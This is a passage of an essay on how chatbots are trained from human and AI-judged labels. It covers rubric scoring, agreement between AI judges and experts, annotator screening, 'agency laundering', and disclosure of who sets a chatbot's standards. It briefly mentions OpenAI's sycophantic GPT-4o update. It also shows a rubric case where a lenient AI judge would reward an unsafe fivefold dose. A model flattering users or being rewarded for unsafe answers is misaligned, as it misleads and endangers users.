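| Uses the patient's weight and test results accurately | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Explains that the results indicate severe acidosis needing cautious treatment | 0.3 | No | Yes |
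| Mentions the risk of correcting too quickly | 0.9 | Yes | No |

The weights add up to 5.3. Answer A scores 2.6, for a reward of 0.49. If the judge is strict about the fourth criterion, Answer B scores 2.0, for a reward of 0.38, because it never gets to the lower dose. A lenient judge might accept the calculation alone, which would raise B's score to 2.7 and its reward to 0.51. Training would then favor B, which recommends five times the reference dose, although a doctor comparing the two would presumably choose A.

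So even with a detailed rubric, the result can depend on the judge's interpretation. The result also depends on the weights, which the researchers set by hand. In the variant that performed best overall, the judge received the whole list and gave a single score from 1 to 10. That could avoid the problem with answer B, but only because the judge decides the trade-offs.

Here, GPT-4o wrote the criteria from the reference answer, and a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, applied them. No annotator compared any answers. If the finished chatbot recommends cautious doses, that caution most plausibly comes from the reference answer and the researchers' priorities. The argument from replacement fits this kind of case best, except that the models' own training also affected how they wrote and applied the criteria.

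### What doctors and lawyers contribute

People can write the criteria too. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Experts in law and finance have written similar rubrics. Some expert criteria are used directly in training. *Autorubric* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded a small model for meeting yes-or-no criteria curated by experts, with an average of 7.4 per request. The number of its answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81.

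Vendors recruit many people for this kind of work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that companies such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier hire programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to train models for clients that include OpenAI and Meta. Pay can reach $150 an hour or more.

Experts hired for their knowledge mostly fit Coyne's evidence role, so their criteria aren't preferences in the everyday sense. A doctor who finds long explanations tedious may still require one because patients need it.

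Screening experts against the developer's gold items would push them back towards extension. Experts also decide things that their training doesn't settle, such as whether to give a frightened patient a blunt prognosis. Lee and colleagues recommend that the gold standard in medicine and law be experts trained to "carefully assign preferences according to strict policies". That phrase combines expert knowledge, the developer's rules and personal preference, and a label could come from any of them.

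### Where AI judges and people disagree

When a criterion is specific enough, it makes little difference whether a person or a model applies it. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini and trained annotators gave the same verdict on 95% of 3,864 items from medical rubrics. Agreement can be lower even with a rubric, as in *LexRubric* (2026), where an AI judge agreed with legal experts on 79% of items (kappa 0.59).

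*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly what happens when the guidelines don't settle the grade. Three qualified examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam, all working from the same question, official answer and grading regulation. On 12 of the answers, the examiners agreed with one another about as well as three leading models did.

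The other three answers reached the right conclusion about a company director's powers but left out the legal provision that decided the case. The regulation doesn't specify how serious such an omission is. One examiner considered the reasoning unusable and gave scores of 1, 1 and 2 out of 10. The other two thought it was good and gave scores between 6 and 8. Of the 26 models, 22 gave these answers average scores between 5 and 8, and none consistently scored them as low as the strict examiner.

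A model could have replaced an examiner on most of the answers without much effect on the scores, but on the three contested answers, replacing the strict examiner would have removed a defensible reading of the regulation. The regulation doesn't cover the point, so the models' agreement can't have come from it. A developer might easily miss the loss because the models agreed so closely with one another, and choosing the judge that best matched the examiners' average would have favored the lenient reading. The study can't show how common this is, because it had only three contested answers, all to one question, and one strict examiner.

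Larger surveys also find that agreement depends on the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies, 13 of which reported simple agreement rates with experts. The rates ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Agreement was 89% for a check of facts in hospital summaries and 73% in a study of mental health counseling, where the criteria were more subjective. Agreement also depends on the human standard used. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but its agreement was 51% under a different standard.

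AI judges can be more lenient or stricter than human raters, so a developer can't correct for the differences by assuming that the judges are always too generous. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians. The clinicians agreed only moderately (kappa 0.47), so the judges' apparent leniency depends on which clinician sets the standard. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the judge rejected 10.8% of legal answers that human raters accepted, and accepted only 0.9% that they rejected. It often marked answers as wrong for being underspecified.

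AI judges sometimes need little correction. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), they agreed with the experts' combined verdicts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which even the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria, and therefore recommends checking a judge separately on each criterion.

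When people review an AI's labels, the labels they approve may not reflect their own judgment. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara asked crowdworkers to tag excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines. When people worked unaided, the majority's tags overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%. One tag, for people who based their decisions on data, went from 4 uses to 19. The reviewers were free to reject any suggestion, and they didn't work faster than the unaided group. Experts might be harder to sway, but a developer can't assume that a label is a person's independent view just because a person approved it.

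### What developers still buy from people

AI judges have not ended the market for human comparisons. Anthropic, for example, was still paying for such comparisons in September 2026. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, notes that many systems that use AI feedback keep some human supervision to maintain the quality of that feedback.

According to Lambert, the other main uses of human data are writing the requests for later stages of training and working on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Buyers have to book work in mathematical reasoning and programming weeks ahead. People who write requests influence which subjects a chatbot is trained on, even if they never compare two answers.

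Demand for people to write rubrics may be less secure. Gunjal and colleagues found that a model trained on physicians' criteria scored 34.8% on part of HealthBench. Training on criteria that a model had written from reference answers worked about as well, at 35.9%, but the score fell to 32.0% when the criteria were written without those answers. A likely reason, described in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that automatically written rubrics tend to emphasize general qualities such as clarity and neglect points that require specialist knowledge.

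Companies are working to close that gap. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) present a method from Handshake AI that writes and refines rubrics without human labels. But they judged the quality of the rubrics by how closely the resulting scores matched those from expert-written rubrics.

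## Deciding whether "human preferences" is a fair description

In much contract work, annotators judge answers by the company's rules rather than their own preferences, and the company stops giving work to those who apply the rules differently. But people who hear that a chatbot was trained on "human preferences" will probably imagine somebody picking the answers they liked. Critics object that the phrase hides the developer's authority over the chatbot's standards. If those standards seem to come from people in general, the public may not think to ask the developer to justify them.

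### Letting somebody else take the responsibility

Coyne is especially concerned about companies that advertise their annotators as trusted experts or representatives of the public, but screen and correct them until they reproduce the company's judgments. If the chatbot then does harm, some of the responsibility appears to pass to the annotators, although the company has kept most of the control. Coyne compares this misattribution to "agency laundering", a term from Rubel, Castro and Pham's *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*.

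One of their examples is a university department chair who wants to stop teaching about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. She could cut the courses herself, but she doesn't want to anger the phlogiston specialists. So she gives the decision to a committee, knowing that its members want the courses gone. When the specialists complain, she replies that it was the committee's decision.

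Rubel and colleagues define agency laundering by five conditions, which could also apply to a chatbot developer:

| Condition | The department chair | A hypothetical developer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is responsible for some matter | She is responsible for the curriculum | It is responsible for how its chatbot behaves |
| The agent makes somebody or something else part of the cause | She appoints a committee | It pays annotators to compare answers |
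| The agent implies that this other party has some morally relevant quality | She implies that the committee is neutral | It implies that the annotators chose freely |
| This obscures how far the agent caused the result | Her colleagues don't know that she picked people who would vote her way | The public doesn't know about the guidelines and the screening |
| The agent therefore fails to account properly for the result | She explains only that the committee decided | It cites "human preferences" instead of defending its rules |

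Using the phrase "human preferences" could help a company meet the third and fourth conditions, but the fifth depends on how the company responds when somebody asks it to explain itself. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had been a mistake to side with the users who liked the new model over its expert testers, when it could have blamed those users.

Rubel and colleagues examined two of Uber's practices and judged them differently because of how open Uber was about each. Uber's app reminded drivers when they were close to an earnings goal, to keep them on the road. The researchers don't consider this laundering, because Uber openly described it as a way to get people to drive. The app also predicted when high demand would raise fares. Uber's chief executive at the time said of these fares, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rubel and colleagues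 do consider this laundering, since Uber had designed the system that set the fares. A developer would be making a similar move if it said that people's preferences, rather than the developer, were setting its chatbot's standards.

People can launder their agency even when their decision is a good one. The chair may be right that phlogiston isn't worth teaching, but she still owes her colleagues her own reasons. Similarly, a developer with excellent guidelines could launder its agency by presenting them as the public's preferences.

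### How a label came to be called a preference

The word "preference" may mislead people even if nobody is trying to avoid responsibility. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) argues that RLHF combined three different ideas. Control engineers minimize a measurable "cost", such as the energy a machine uses. Psychologists studying animals used "reward" for whatever reinforces a behavior, and computer scientists turned it into a number for a program to maximize. "Preference" came from philosophy and economics, where it describes how a person compares options.

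In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences can be represented on a single numerical scale, called utility, if they meet four conditions. The person must be able to compare any two options, must not have circular preferences (such as A over B, B over C and C over A), and must meet two further conditions about gambles. Choosing rationally then means maximizing expected utility. Lambert says RLHF relies on this theorem to justify giving each answer a score, but that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF. For example, people's preferences drift as they label and change with how a question is framed.

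The theorem is also about one person, whereas a reward model usually learns from many people at once. Imagine that three annotators compare the same three answers:

- Annotator 1 ranks them A, B, C.
- Annotator 2 ranks them B, C, A.
- Annotator 3 ranks them C, A, B.

In this example, three annotators each choose consistently among three answers, but two of them choose A over B, two choose B over C, and two choose C over A. A reward model fitted to all nine choices would give the three answers the same score, as if the annotators were indifferent. None of them is, so the scores don't represent any annotator's preferences, even though the labels record real ones.

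Lambert and colleagues also question the assumption that a reward model's only preferences are those in its training labels. The model starts out as a language model, so it may keep biases from its earlier training that neither the annotators nor the developer intended. Lambert and colleagues regard a reward model as a target for training rather than an accurate representation of human values. They also think developers should tell users which preferences they intended a chatbot to have.

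*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) argues that "alignment" is similarly vague. The political theorist Ernesto Laclau used "empty signifier" for a term that can unite people because it has no fixed meaning, which leaves powerful groups free to supply one. Hardly anyone objects to aligning AI with human values, but to collect data, somebody must decide which values count and who interprets them. The general term hides those decisions, and "human preferences" can hide them too.

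Kirk and colleagues sort datasets by whether the developer asks about quality in general or about named qualities, and by who decides what the words mean:

| | The developer defines the terms in detail | The annotators interpret the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Quality in general | OpenAI's Reddit summaries: which summary is best? | Public votes on rival chatbots: which answer is better? |
| Named qualities | Google's LaMDA chatbot: is the answer safe and informative? | Anthropic's 2022 assistant: which reply is more helpful? |

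The questions in the top row sound almost the same, but OpenAI's annotators had detailed guidance on what "best" meant and the voters had none. Someone who knew only the questions would wrongly conclude that both groups had simply given their own opinions.

Even a dataset of free choices can be described misleadingly. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset consists of Reddit users' upvotes, which the researchers treat as a sign of helpfulness in its documentation. Nobody told those users what to upvote, so some may have upvoted a comment because it was funny.

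Kirk and colleagues ask developers to state which approach they are using, but don't recommend one. They warn that leaving the definitions open doesn't remove the problem of power. A few US crowdworkers may shape a chatbot for the whole world, and a phrase like "human preferences" makes this harder to notice.

### Whose preferences InstructGPT followed

OpenAI's researchers address the problem in the "Who are we aligning to?" section of the InstructGPT paper. They point out that the literature often refers to "human preferences" or "human values", whereas their own model reflects the preferences of the labelers, the researchers who instructed them, and OpenAI's customers.

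The customers wrote most of the requests, so they influenced what the chatbot learned even though they didn't judge any answers. Their interests could differ from those of their own users. The paper's example is a customer who wants people to spend as much time as possible on its platform. Annotators couldn't tell from a request how the customer would use the answer. The customers weren't typical of the public. For most of the project, OpenAI chose them from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, so the selection favored people in those employees' networks.

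The researchers don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences, and they think one model can't be aligned with everyone's preferences at once. They suggest training models that different groups could adapt to their own values, but note that such a model might still affect people outside the group.

Kirk and colleagues praise the paper for explaining how the researchers, the labelers and OpenAI each influenced the preferences. It would be hard to accuse its authors of agency laundering, because they described their own part in the result.

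But that account only partly answers a complaint about public wording. Suppose the department chair published an article on university governance admitting why she had picked her committee, but kept telling the specialists that the committee had decided. She still would not have explained herself to the people who asked. Most ChatGPT users will never read the discussion section of a 2022 research paper, and the paper covers only the models that OpenAI trained for that project. OpenAI also published the annotators' full instructions at the time but later deleted them, according to Lambert, who recovered a copy and put it online.

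The paper's title avoids the difficulty by using the term "human feedback". A contractor who applies an employer's rule is still giving feedback, even if the preference behind it is the employer's.

### Defenses of the phrase

Researchers can defend "preference" as a technical term for the result of a comparison, much as physicists define "work" so that someone who carries a suitcase across a level floor at a steady speed does no work on it. This is a good defense of using the word in an equation or the name of a data file, but it doesn't justify conclusions that depend on the ordinary meaning. For example, a model that predicts which answers contractors marked doesn't necessarily share people's values.

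According to *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of companies' documentation, most developers don't claim that their objectives represent human values, but Anthropic and Alibaba do. In its documents for Claude 3 and 3.7, Anthropic describes its method as aligning Claude with human values. In its documents for Qwen 2, Alibaba describes the later stages of training as bringing the model into harmony with human values. Anthropic bases its claim partly on its constitution, which draws on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so the claim doesn't depend only on annotators' choices.

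Another defense of the phrase is that annotators do make choices. Anthropic's annotators in 2022, for example, applied priorities that nobody had written down for them. Leaving people out of the description would also be unfair to the annotators. *Decoding Alignment* uses the term "labor obfuscation" for the way companies hide how much their models depend on human work.

But the members of the phlogiston committee also choose, and they may all vote sincerely, even though the chair controls the result by picking them. Rubel and colleagues contrast her with a chair who knows that any full committee would cut the courses, but appoints one because she believes in democratic governance. The second chair has to explain only why she appointed a committee. By the same reasoning, a developer that recruited a representative group of annotators and accepted their choices could fairly say that they decided,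 even if it had correctly guessed the result. It could not fairly say so if it had kept only people who agreed with it.

Coyne's paper offers a third defense, that the developer often ought to set the standard. A company's interest in its reputation, and perhaps in free speech, gives it some right to decide how its chatbot talks. Leaving the judgment with the company also makes clear who should answer for any harm. If annotators had real authority, the company would have grounds for not overruling them, and there might be nobody to hold responsible. But Coyne also sees a danger of elitism and paternalism when a few designers decide for everyone.

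This is a defense of the developer's authority, so it is an odd reason to use a phrase that hides that authority. A company may also have aims its annotators have no reason to share. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI gave three goals for its models, one of which was to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. If a contractor rejected an answer because it might get OpenAI sued, it would be natural to call that OpenAI's preference.

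Guidelines also have an advantage over annotators' tastes, because outsiders can read and dispute them. Suppose a chatbot refuses to joke about religion. If a written rule forbids such jokes, critics can propose exceptions and the company can revise the rule. If the refusal comes from the tastes of thousands of annotators, there is no rule to criticize, and the company may not know why its chatbot refuses. The public may therefore be better off with labels that follow guidelines closely.

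That advantage depends on companies publishing their guidelines, which they rarely do. Lambert points out that outsiders can't check whether a commercial model reflects the instructions its annotators received. Even a company that published its guidelines and proved that its annotators had followed them would have no reason to call the labels human preferences, because it could say that its annotators applied its guidelines and link to them.

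### What developers disclose

*Decoding Alignment* covers documents released over about three years for six families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. It asks ten questions about each family, such as who chose the objectives and how the company selected its annotators, and grades the information from 0 (none) to 4 (complete). Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed much, mostly in 2022 and 2023, and their disclosures then declined sharply or stopped. For half the families, no document explicitly stated who chose the objectives.

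For Llama 2, Meta reported collecting about 1.4 million comparisons. It also described testing annotators' reading, writing and handling of sensitive topics, although these tests may have applied only to people who wrote example answers. The Llama 4 model card mentioned only a combination of human data from vendors and synthetic (model-generated) data. OpenAI's documents for its models from GPT-4 to GPT-5 had nothing new about how it hired or trained annotators.

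Anthropic acknowledges its workers in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, which explain that outside platforms engage and manage them and that one of their tasks is to select preferred outputs. Anthropic uses these selections to train models "to align with those preferences", and its system card of September 2026 still refers to "preference selection". Readers will naturally assume that the preferences belong to the workers, which may be true, but they would need to see the instructions and checks to know.

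*Decoding Alignment* suggests reasons for the decline other than secrecy: companies now write more about new abilities, may have little new to report about human feedback, and rely more on AI feedback. Models generated most of the data for the later stages of Llama 3's training, for example. If people supplied only a small part of the data, "trained on human preferences" may exaggerate their role even if they judged freely.

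Developers have been more open about how they want their models to behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, says the company's models should follow a chain of command that includes the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, businesses that build on its models, and users, even when some people might disagree with the result. It adds that if the models decided which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be ruling on morality at a very broad level.

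In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, which it described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Under the new version, models should serve what people value, but within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. This makes the company's authority clearer than the phrase "human preferences" does. But OpenAI also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, so outsiders have less to go on when guessing which of two equally accurate answers the company would have wanted an annotator to choose.

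### Projects that ask people what they think

"Human preferences" describes some projects more fairly than others, and some give people more of a say. Kirk and Röttger, who co-wrote *The Empty Signifier Problem* with other researchers, later helped create PRISM, the dataset in which one person gave the same greeting three very different scores. About 1,500 people from 75 countries answered questions about themselves and what they wanted from chatbots, then talked with 21 language models and rated the replies. Because PRISM links each rating to the rater's survey answers, researchers can find out whose preferences a result reflects.

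But PRISM has nationally representative samples only for the UK and the US, and some of its ratings probably don't reflect settled views. No developer had promised to act on the results, so in Coyne's terms, participants gave evidence about their preferences but had no authority over any chatbot.

Jury learning, which Coyne discusses as an example of the authority role, deals with disagreement after people have labeled the data. Its inventors trained a model to predict how each individual annotator would label a new item, such as an online comment that might be toxic. The system's user then chooses which people or groups make up an imaginary jury, and in what proportions.

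Suppose the model predicts that 70% of women and 40% of men would call a comment toxic. For a jury of six women and six men, the average would be 55%, so the comment would probably come down. With three women and nine men, the average would be 47.5%, and it would probably stay up. Ordinary methods also give some groups more influence than others, but with jury learning, somebody has to choose the balance openly.

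The person who picks the jury could still pick one that gives the desired verdict, like the chair with her committee. The system also only predicts what the jurors would have said about the comment, without having them deliberate or vote, so a poor prediction could attribute to them opinions they don't hold.

In Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment that involved Anthropic, about 1,000 adults in the United States proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. The researchers turned the principles with broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it, using an AI judge to apply the principles. *Decoding Alignment* reports that this model was less biased on many social dimensions and more willing to engage with contentious topics than a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution.

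The participants all lived in the United States, and they chose general principles rather than answers. The researchers decided how to turn the participants' statements into usable principles, and the AI judge's ratings determined how each principle applied in a particular conversation. The model could fairly be described as "trained on principles that a group of Americans supported". Calling it "trained on Americans' preferences" would suggest that people had judged the answers themselves.

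Anthropic seems to have adopted at least one of the public's ideas. Claude 3's constitution included a new principle on respect for disability rights, which *Decoding Alignment* thinks most likely came from this project. Otherwise, as of 2025, the survey had found no major developer that let the public define its objectives as part of its normal process.

### Rewriting the description

Three invented datasets show how a company could replace "trained on human preferences" with something more accurate.

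For the first dataset, a vendor hires 300 contractors in Kenya and the Philippines to compare answers using the company's 60 pages of guidelines. Contractors must match the company's answers on at least 80% of gold items to stay on the project, and they aren't paid for labels that a reviewer rejects.

For the second, 90 crowdworkers in the United States talk to a chatbot about whatever they like and choose the more helpful of two replies. The company doesn't define "helpful" or check their choices against its own. The 25 busiest workers make three quarters of the choices.

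For the third, a polling firm recruits 3,000 adults in Canada to match the population by age, sex and region. The participants ask their own questions and pick the answer they would rather receive. The company sets no correct answers and removes only people who fail basic attention checks.

| Dataset | Replacement for "trained on human preferences" | Facts that the description needs |
|---|---|---|
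| Audited contract work | "Trained on comparisons in which paid contractors applied our guidelines" | Who wrote the guidelines and where to read them; the 80% rule; the effect of a rejected label on pay; how contractors could challenge a reviewer |
| Loosely instructed crowdwork | "Trained on 90 paid US crowdworkers' judgments of which reply was more helpful" | The exact question; the lack of a definition; how the company recruited and kept workers; the share of choices made by the busiest 25 |
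| Representative survey | "Trained on the preferences of a representative sample of Canadian adults" | How the firm found participants and how many refused; the exact question; whom the company removed; how it combined conflicting choices |

Each replacement is longer than the original but still fits on a product page, which could link to the other facts. Agreement rates belong there too, with some explanation. If the contractors agree with one another 90% of the time, they are probably applying the guidelines consistently, whereas a rate of only 60% among the Canadians may accurately reflect how much their tastes differ.

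"Preferences" fits the third dataset because people chose what they wanted for themselves. The crowdworkers were also free to use their own judgment, but someone can judge one reply more helpful and still prefer the other because it is funnier.

A description that fits a dataset may not fit the finished chatbot. If the company trains it on 45,000 choices by the Canadians and 2 million labels from an AI judge applying its own principles, people supplied only about 2% of the comparisons. The company should then state what share came from each source.

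Small changes to the labels can matter as well. Suppose the company's staff replace the Canadians' choices on every political question, which affects 4% of the comparisons. The description would still be accurate for the other 96%, but wrong about the political questions, where people are most likely to care who decided. The company could fix it by adding "except on political questions, where our staff chose the answers".
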